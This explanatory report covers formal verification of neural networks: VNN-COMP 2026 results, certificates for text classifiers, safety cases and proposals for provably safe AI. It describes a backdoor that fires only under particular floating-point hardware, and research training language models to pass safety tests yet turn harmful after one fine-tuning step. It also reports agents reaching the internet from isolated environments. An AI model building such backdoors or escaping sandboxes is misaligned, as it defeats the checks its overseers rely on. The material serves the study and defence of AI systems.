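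Attention also makes every position depend on every other, so tracing bounds back to the input takes more computation as the text gets longer. Shi and colleagues reduce this computation by bounding attention layers in a forward pass and the other layers in a backward pass.

Normalisation layers add another division. A typical one subtracts the mean of the numbers at a position and divides by their standard deviation. If the verifier can only bound the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the division may multiply errors by anything from 1 to 10. If the lower bound is close to zero, the bounds on the layer's output can become extremely wide.

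Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". They tested ten models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. The specification allowed slight changes to the numbers that represent some words, to approximate replacing those words with synonyms. Their bounds were tighter than earlier ones on most tasks but took longer to compute. These models label text, so the results do not cover the loop in which a language model writes it.

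### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids these calculations by replacing the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee for such classifiers in 2019. If f gives a label with probability p > ½ under the noise, then g gives that label to every image within a distance of

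R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The theorem is exact, but nobody knows p exactly for a large network, so one has to estimate it by running f on many noisy copies of the image. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R about 3.8σ. Unlike a sound verifier, the procedure therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a distance. But it needs only the network's labels and works on any architecture, including networks far too large for bound propagation.

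The guarantee covers g, not f. Suppose f has a backdoor that makes it mislabel exactly one image. Random noise almost never produces that image, so g can label it correctly and receive a certificate for it even though f gets it wrong. To get the guarantee, a developer has to deploy g, which runs f many times for each answer. f must also be accurate on noisy images, which usually requires training it on them.

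A distance of 1.16 also allows only small changes when they are spread evenly across an image. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, every pixel can change by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, each number can change by only about 0.003, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels.

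## What verifiers have proved so far, and where they have been wrong

The best public record of what verifiers can do is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run all the entrants' tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often about 100 seconds.

A correct "verified" or "violated" earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Answering "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15/16 chance (about 94%) of being right. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

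The penalty discourages careless answers but does not force tools to be sound. SobolBox, one of the entrants, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and answers "verified" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers counted 204 of these "verified" answers as correct and penalised only two of SobolBox's answers. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, so they accept a "verified" answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

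### Results in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, as it has every year since 2021. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, ahead of PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726) and NNV (1,150). Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. The organisers penalised none of Vibecheck's answers in the main track.

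α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of the instances (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%) and left 208 open (6%). Its one remaining answer drew a penalty. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of tiny text classifiers, and without that benchmark the shares are 68% proved, 23% refuted and 9% open. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting into cases. It refuted 1,007 instances but proved only 544, so most of the winner's proofs apparently needed more than one round of bounds.

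*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks under the same scoring. The number of tools has nearly doubled since then, but the two years' scores cannot be used to measure progress because the set of benchmarks changed. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed for comparing results from year to year.

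The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a few of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
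| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Aircraft, photographs and transformers

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks. Four properties apply to all of them and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances. Three tools settled every instance within the limit of 116 seconds each. When the benchmark's creators first tested these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. The proofs cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed, so they are relevant to real flight situations. The 47 refutations also matter because each includes a situation in which a network gives advice that its specification forbids.

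The classifiers sort colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into 100 kinds of object, and the property is local robustness. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, first removed every photograph for which plain CROWN could prove the property. α,β-CROWN then proved it for 64% of the harder cases that remained, so the share among all photographs would be higher.

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them with attention layers, much as a language model processes tokens. The two in the competition have two and three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation layers with a kind that is easier to verify. The specification lets each of an image's 3,072 numbers change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level, which allows roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to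 all of these changes for 123 of the 200 photographs in the benchmark.

Another tool, ACT, answered "verified" for all 200 and got full marks. Nobody could contradict it, because the benchmark's designers had removed the photographs for which they could find counterexamples. The designers warn that this benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so the 77 proofs that only ACT claims deserve some caution.

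Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, measured what happens without this kind of selection. He took image classifiers trained to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test photographs for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per photograph. One network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly. The verifier certified 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 and ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider network of the same design classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. This supports the worry that larger networks are harder to certify. But for networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the verifier certified about 35% of photographs and ran out of time on 1.3% at both widths.

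### The largest networks and the smallest changes

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. Each of its 18 specifications starts from one photograph and lets part or all of it vary, from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. No tool proved anything about the traffic sign classifiers, which are about a hundred times smaller but restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1.

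Most certified changes to images are tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests classifiers for indoor robots, with up to 7.4 million weights, under camera movements. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre for shifts and a four-thousandth of a degree for rotations. Verifiers can check some small networks over a much wider range of inputs. One set of 12 networks, with at most six inputs and about 4,000 weights, certifies the safety of simple control systems. The property has to hold over each system's entire permitted range of states. α,β-CROWN proved six of these instances and refuted the other six.

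GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, almost 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the vision transformers above. Developers mostly keep the sizes of current frontier models secret. Splitting a network across several GPUs may eventually help verifiers handle larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a branch-and-bound proof with the weights split between two GPUs, but the network was one of the competition's 100-object classifiers, so the proof did not extend the record for size.

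### Certificates for text

The benchmark of tiny text classifiers, safeNLP, concerns filters that could screen messages for a chatbot. One is supposed to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. Marco Casadio and colleagues built its specifications in several steps:

1. They took a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words and by having a language model rephrase it.
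2. They used a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each variant into a list of numbers, and worked with 30 numbers per sentence.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all the variants, which means a range for each of the 30 numbers.
4. They required the classifier to give the same label everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof covers every variant in the box, including many that nobody generated. But it applies only to the final classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not to Sentence-BERT. A new paraphrase may land outside the box. A refutation is also weaker than it sounds, because the counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

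The sentiment classifiers in the previous section are transformers, so the proofs about them also cover attention layers, but each proof still covers only small changes to a single sentence.

A different kind of certificate works with language models of any size because it doesn't require analyzing their internals. Kumar and colleagues proposed a procedure called erase-and-check in 2023. Suppose a safety filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens of nonsense to evade it. The procedure runs the filter on the full text and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing tokens one at a time from the end. It rejects the text if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so the procedure always rejects the attacker's text, whichever tokens were added. The guarantee doesn't cover rephrased requests or requests that the filter would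 have missed anyway, and a harmless text is rejected if the filter wrongly flags any of its 21 versions.

All of these certificates concern the label that a text receives. None of them covers what a language model writes in reply.

### False proofs and hidden counterexamples

Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2026 main track, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty. NeuralSAT received 94 and nnenum 58, most of them on safeNLP. Agate received 955, at least partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. These figures include both false proofs and claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. The second fault is far less dangerous because anyone can detect it by running the network.

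Catching false proofs requires test cases with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, half of which are satisfiable. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on these networks.

The α,β-CROWN team contributed SoundnessBench, which has 60 instances on two networks. Its designers planted counterexamples in some of the specifications. These were meant to be hard to find with the usual search, which changes the input step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. SuperSimple, which relies on that search, found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Five tools each proved 14 instances, which suggests that the other 46 all have counterexamples.

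A verifier found planted behaviour that an ordinary search missed, which is encouraging for anyone worried about backdoors. PyRAT found only 7 of the counterexamples but received no penalty, because it gave no answer on the remaining 39 instances. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN received its only one here, on its own team's benchmark. So even the leading verifier can give a wrong answer, and a low error rate on a benchmark does not show that a particular proof is correct.

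### Disputes about counterexamples

Rounding in computer arithmetic makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance. In the two-pixel network with x₀ = (0.8, 0.4) and ε = 0.14999, the left pixel can fall to 0.65001, so the score for "light" is at least 1.30002 and the property holds. But an image whose left pixel is 0.64999 has a score of 1.29998, which is below 1.3. If the rules tolerate that pixel, one tool can correctly prove the property while another refutes it with a valid counterexample.

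In 2026 the organisers stopped tolerating inputs outside the permitted range. They run the network on each submitted input, using a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample counts and every tool that answered "verified" is wrong. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. In the example, a permitted image with a score of 1.30002 is in the second group.

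Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference program rounds too, so for inputs very close to the boundary, the verdict may depend on which program runs the network. In those cases, "violated" means the property failed in one particular implementation.

### When the deployed network is a different function

Rounding is a more serious problem when somebody exploits it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrates such attacks and argues that a verifier which models rounding incorrectly gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights. Several verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this is not enough. Such a verifier correctly bounds the function the network would compute in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network computes a slightly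 different one.

The difference arises because the order of additions can change the result on a computer. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 can't be represented exactly and rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

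Careful interval arithmetic rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. A verifier that adds in the first order gets limits of 0 and 2, which contain both results, but one that adds in the second order gets exactly 1. That bound is correct for the exact sum but wrong for a machine that adds in the first order and gets 0. Verification therefore requires knowing which orders the deployed network might use. Szász and colleagues define a deployed network as verified only if every output it could produce, under any order of addition that might occur, has the property.

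An attacker can use this to build a backdoor triggered by the machine running the network rather than by a particular input. Suppose a neuron adds the constants 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order. The exact result is 1, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0. A later layer subtracts this result from 1, multiplies the difference by 1,000 and adds the product to the score for a wrong label. In exact arithmetic this adds nothing, so the verifier can certify the network. On the 32-bit machine it adds 1,000 to the wrong label's score for every input. Tests on a machine with higher precision would miss the backdoor. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic in this way, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs.

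The attack requires control over the weights and knowledge of the machine that will run them. Rounding error is less likely to invalidate a proof about a network that nobody has tampered with, as long as the proof has some margin. For the two-pixel network with ε = 0.1, the score for "light" exceeds 1.3 by at least 0.1, which is far more than the rounding error in so few operations. For a large network from an unknown maker, we can't assume that the error is small. Unless somebody has bounded it, the proof shows only that the property holds for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

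### Verifying the program that runs

One response is to verify the code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some improved considerably after the team released an earlier version of the benchmark in 2023, but software verifiers are still limited to much smaller networks than the specialised tools can handle.

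Another response is to make sure that rounding never changes the result. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that 32-bit arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a neuron's weights and inputs are all whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms it adds total at most 2²⁴, then every partial sum is exact, whatever the order of addition. The same holds for suitable binary fractions. The backdoor neuron above doesn't meet this condition because the absolute values of its terms total 2²⁵ + 1.

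Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 small networks on every input of a stated kind. One has 31,298 weights and checks the final digit of 16-digit card numbers, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ of them. But a language model wrote these networks' weights from a description of the task, so they were not learned through training. Most of them are small whole numbers or short binary fractions, which is why the method works so well on these networks. The certificates also assume ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and fail for the faster, less precise formats that many AI chips use.

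For other weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compute a limit on the rounding error layer by layer. If the exact score exceeds its threshold by more than this limit, the deployed network gives the same answer regardless of the order in which it adds numbers. One of their networks, which reads Roman numerals, exceeds its threshold by 57 times the limit. Developers can also convert a network to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding is easier to control, and then verify the result.

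### Proofs that another program can check

None of this protects against bugs in the verifier, but having a separate program check its proof does. For the network from the previous section with the output w = ReLU(x) − x/2, the verifier can prove that w is never negative by outputting only the two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0, and the multiplier β = ½ that it found for each. A short program can then confirm with exact fractions that the two cases cover every x and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it made rounding errors while searching.

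Such a checker can be much simpler than a verifier, so people can examine it more thoroughly. This would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because an AI system wrote most of its code. But the proof has to cover every case, and even a small image classifier can need hundreds of thousands of cases. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require proofs from all entrants. A checked proof would still apply only to the exact function, so the developer would also have to show that the proved margin exceeds the rounding error on the machine that runs the network.

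## The distance between a provable property and safety

Even a perfect proof about the program that actually runs shows only that the program meets its specification. Someone still has to argue separately that a network that meets it is safe. To prove a language model safe, researchers would first have to write safety down as a condition that a verifier can check.

### Outputs, effects and aims

Consider an assistant, a language model that answers people's questions, and the requirement that it must not help cause a death.

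A condition on outputs is the easiest to write down. Let X contain every prompt of up to 10,000 tokens, and let P hold if the reply contains none of the poison recipes on a fixed list. The specification is exact, because X is finite and a short program can check P for any reply, but no existing verifier could prove it for a large model. A reply can also satisfy P and still contain a listed recipe in other words, or a recipe missing from the list. Replacing the list with a trained classifier that scores how dangerous a reply is would catch many paraphrases. But a proof would then show only that the classifier scores all the model's replies as safe, and the classifier makes mistakes.

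No condition on a model's reply alone can fully capture safety, because the same reply may save one person and kill another. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can both ask how much of a common painkiller destroys the liver.

One could instead put the condition on effects and require that no reply lead to a death that a refusal would have prevented. Checking this means predicting who reads the reply, what they do next and what they would have done after a refusal. The condition also needs a threshold above zero deaths, which would rule out every useful assistant, because an assistant that plans car journeys for millions of people will plan some that end in fatal crashes. Perhaps its routes should be no more dangerous than the ones people would have chosen themselves, but then one has to specify how to estimate that danger and whether to allow a route that is safer for the driver but more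 dangerous for cyclists.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. It points to existing formal definitions of harm and causation, but whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

They also consider requiring that the assistant never give advice that it *believes* will lead to a death. Nobody would have to predict what actually happens, but the verifier would need a function that takes the weights and a prompt and returns the model's beliefs. Nobody knows how to write that function for a large network. Until someone does, P is undefined and there is nothing to prove, however powerful the verifier. An assistant that met the condition could still cause a death by mistake.

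Developers can fall back on a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an assistant could reduce complaints by talking people out of complaining.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build the missing pieces explicitly. A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In a typical case, the guarantee has the form

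for every world model W under consideration, the probability under W that the system violates the specification is at most δ,

where δ is 0 if the verifier has an outright proof. Local robustness certificates need no world model because they relate a network's inputs only to its outputs.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from black-box simulators learned from data to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. The verifier scale has eleven levels. Ad-hoc testing is near the bottom, and the top level is a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need a verifier from one of the top three levels, which can at least calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

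Under the proposal, the verifier can check each action the system proposes, so nobody has to analyse the network's weights. If the verifier proves the action acceptable, it doesn't matter how the network came up with it. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying large networks. Developers can also let a system act only for a limited period before it needs a new proof, so the world model doesn't have to cover as much of the future. They would need a safe fallback for when no proof arrives, since a self-driving car cannot simply switch off on a motorway.

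Most of the difficulty is then in making the world model accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe under the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The limit on the error rate must also hold for the actions the system actually chooses. A system that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the verifier will tend to find plans about which the model is mistaken, so an error rate measured on ordinary events may be much too low.

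People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This is sound in the same way as bound propagation, and it can be just as loose. If the set includes everything a reader could do with a reply, the verifier has to reject the answer about painkillers, along with most advice on knives, ladders and medicine. A narrower set would let more replies through, but somebody would have to justify excluding the reader who uses the painkiller answer to poison someone.

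Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must itself be able to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. But this doesn't show that people could audit such a model. The verifier's model also has to be right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

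Dalrymple worked at ARIA, a British government research agency, which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.

### Proofs as locks

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems whose general intelligence matches or exceeds that of people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Under its plan, processors would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. An untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof, because a separate checker would reject an invalid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks.

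They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Design software would produce only what is provably safe for humans, and neither DNA synthesis machines nor the drones meant to spread the virus would run without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that if a system has no proof of safety, hostile AI will very likely find its weaknesses. Gödel's completeness theorem doesn't support this claim, because it doesn't imply that every safe system has a proof of its safety. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms, and a statement can be true of the actual system but false in another such structure. Gödel's unprovable truths are of this kind. A safe finite machine with a precise specification does have a proof of its safety, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find.

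### Biology, physics and other people's servers

Proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require knowledge that biologists don't have. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the demand for such a proof a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of a minimal bacterial cell was a major achievement. By comparison, a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm.

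A simulation also needs a starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that must be observed. Google researchers needed years and 1.4 million gigabytes of data to map about a millionth of one human brain.

Revisions to physics are a smaller problem. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's concern that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. But physicists have tested their theories very thoroughly at everyday energies, and Dalrymple and colleagues would also require that the system never leave the conditions where those theories are known to be accurate.

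Some properties of physical systems can also be proved without simulating them. If someone pulls a weight on a spring one centimetre from its resting position and lets go, conservation of energy implies that it will never be more than one centimetre from that position, however long it swings. This is an invariant, like the purchasing agent's budget. Nobody knows of a comparable law that would imply that a strand of DNA is harmless.

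A more modest specification avoids the biology by requiring the synthesis machine to reject any sequence that lacks a valid digital signature from a biosafety committee. Existing methods can check whether the machine's software obeys this rule, because that is a question about a program. Tegmark and Omohundro's design includes signature checks of this sort, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection from biology therefore defeats the demand for proofs of harmlessness, but not provable restrictions on the machine. The committee still has to judge which sequences are harmful, and it can be wrong.

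Changing what is proved similarly helps with purely digital harm. Suppose an AI agent sends ordinary-looking requests to databases across the internet, and one sequence of requests would trigger an undiscovered bug. A proof that the agent never sends that sequence would need a world model that includes the code of every server the agent might contact. It is far easier to prove that one server withstands every sequence of requests, because the proof concerns only that server. Such proofs protect the infrastructure around an AI system but establish nothing about the system's own behaviour. They also don't cover harm that bypasses the verified machines, such as persuading a person to do something dangerous.

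A buyer who receives a proof about a synthesis machine can check the logic but still has to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to its chips. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. In one attack, called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using hardware with its own proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with a device. These measures make an attack harder, but the proofs behind them depend on a model of the hardware. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine and has to trust the company's claim that the proof is about the model that is answering.

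The history of bridge building is somewhat encouraging. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. We could require an AI system that designs bridges to prove that each design follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could check the proof. But engineers wrote those rules for people who want their bridges to stand, and a designer who wanted a collapse could look for a bridge that satisfies every rule and still falls down.

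Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he objects to the claims made for it. He thinks that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for existing tools, and that a world model only replaces this problem with the problem of showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather have developers ask directly what could go wrong and why. His objection about size is weaker when the verifier checks actions instead of weights. He is right about world models, but replacing the problem can still help if the new one is easier to check. It is easier for the signature rule, but not for the assistant that must not help cause a death.

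Better AI may produce proofs faster than people can, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to also help draft and criticise specifications. But a theorem prover cannot determine whether a proposed specification captures what people care about, so someone still has to decide that.

### What a certificate does not survive

A certificate covers one fixed set of weights, but developers often release updated versions of their models or fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). A verifier would have to run again after each change. Wurm's results on uncertain weights imply that verifying a whole range of possible weights in advance is harder than verifying a single set.

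Tests have the same limitation in a more extreme form. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that no amount of querying a model can establish how it will behave after even one more training step, because two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still respond very differently to training.

Two networks that compute the same function can compute very different functions after the same training step. For example, the network f(x) = w₂w₁x returns x for every x both when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and when w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 100, so no test of their outputs can distinguish the two versions. If each is trained for one step on a single example with input 1 and target 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.01 times the other weight. In the first version, both weights become 1.01 and the function becomes 1.0201x.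 In the second, w₁ rises from 0.01 to 1.01 while w₂ hardly changes, and the function becomes about 101x.

A model is aligned if it produces none of the input–output pairs on a given forbidden list, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one gradient step of any size on given update data. For any network that meets standard regularity conditions, any non-empty list and any non-empty update data, however harmless, alignment does not imply robust alignment, and unlimited queries cannot certify robust alignment. The proof replaces the weight matrices of the last two layers, W₂W₁, with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁), which leaves the network's function unchanged, and chooses A so that one training step produces a forbidden output. A single step can install up to h − 1 forbidden pairs, where h is the width of the hidden layer.

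A network fails the definition if even one step size makes it unsafe, including one that no developer would use. The theorem also shows only that each network has a twin that becomes unsafe after such a step, and ordinary training may rarely produce one. Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained language models, including one with about 3 billion weights, to have this flaw. The models passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty, but after one step on harmless data they answered harmful requests, leaked information that was supposed to have been removed, and gave dishonest answers. The effect persisted across different step sizes and hundreds of further steps. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on a few examples, sometimes harmless ones, can also remove the safeguards of models that nobody has sabotaged.

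The theorem limits only testers who cannot see the weights. In the two-weight example, anyone who reads the file can see that one version is lopsided, and anyone who knows the update can compute its result. A developer can also test or verify the model again after each update.

Changing a network's numerical precision can invalidate a certificate, even without further training. To save memory, developers often store weights in formats with few digits. One 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. If someone stored the two-pixel network this way, without the scaling factors that normally accompany the format, the weights of 1 and −1 would stay the same, but the score for "dark" would change from 1.3 to 1.5. With ε = 0.1, the score for "light" can be as low as 1.4, so a property that held before the conversion would fail after it.

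New tools change what a network's outputs do, even when the network stays the same. A model that only recommends actions becomes an agent once somebody asks for its recommendations as commands and runs them in a loop, which Hatfield-Dodds describes as a trivial addition. A proof about the text would remain valid, but any argument that the text was harmless because a person would read it first would fail.

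Longer tasks can also reveal new behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet from environments meant to be isolated. Any guarantee that assumed isolation would have failed in those cases.

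### Safety cases

Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They can combine proofs, test results, estimates and expert judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means the risk is not unacceptable. A safety case makes a weaker claim than a proof does, but the claim is about the risk itself rather than a formal substitute for it.

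On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. They recommend, for example, that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, have their own models attack the sandboxes that confine them, and pause a run automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move from research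 to internal use or from internal use to release.

A developer might argue in a safety case that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company, because the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, the sandbox would probably hold if it did, and a monitor would probably catch an escape in time. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by rerunning the July incident in simulation, and found that the system could have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is useful evidence for the third claim, but it comes from OpenAI's own test on an attack it already knew about.

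In a safety case, how the claims combine matters as much as the evidence for each. If a sandbox fails once in 100 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in 100, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, provided the failures are independent. If one sandbox failure in ten also disables the monitor, both fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. A capable model might look for such a shared weakness, so the safety case has to give reasons to believe the failures are independent. A formal proof can support part of the argument, for instance that the program which pauses a run always does so when the monitor raises an alarm. That proof doesn't establish that the monitor, which is a trained network, will raise the alarm when it should.

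## Networks designed and trained to be checkable

Security engineers often assume that a complex system will be secure only if its makers restrict how they build it from the start. Securing an arbitrary system afterwards is much harder. Programmers can easily make sure that a program they write entirely themselves has no backdoor and always stops, but they may be unable to establish either for an unknown program downloaded from the internet. Critics of post-hoc verification apply the same reasoning to AI. They doubt that anyone can take 175 billion weights from an ordinary training run and prove them safe, but they think more restrictive methods could reliably produce provably safe systems.

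Programming languages show how such a restriction works. A C program can write past the end of a block of memory, a common cause of break-ins, so people have to search every C program for this mistake. No program that compiles in the safe part of Rust can contain it. Programmers give up some freedom for this guarantee, which covers only certain kinds of mistake. The equivalent for neural networks would be a training method with an invariant, a property that every network it produces is certain to have. Ordinary training of a feed-forward network guarantees that the network will halt, but nobody knows of an invariant that would make it safe.

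### Whether a system that knows a lot can be readable

The rule is useful only if there is another way to build a capable AI system. Such a system has to know countless facts, for example that tyres are usually black but look brown when they are muddy. If people write these facts into the code, it becomes too long for anyone to survey. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, has tried to write down common sense this way, and learned systems overtook it long ago. If the system learns the facts instead, the code that people write can be short and clear. The code that trained GPT-3 was also fairly short and clear, but nobody can read the network it produced.

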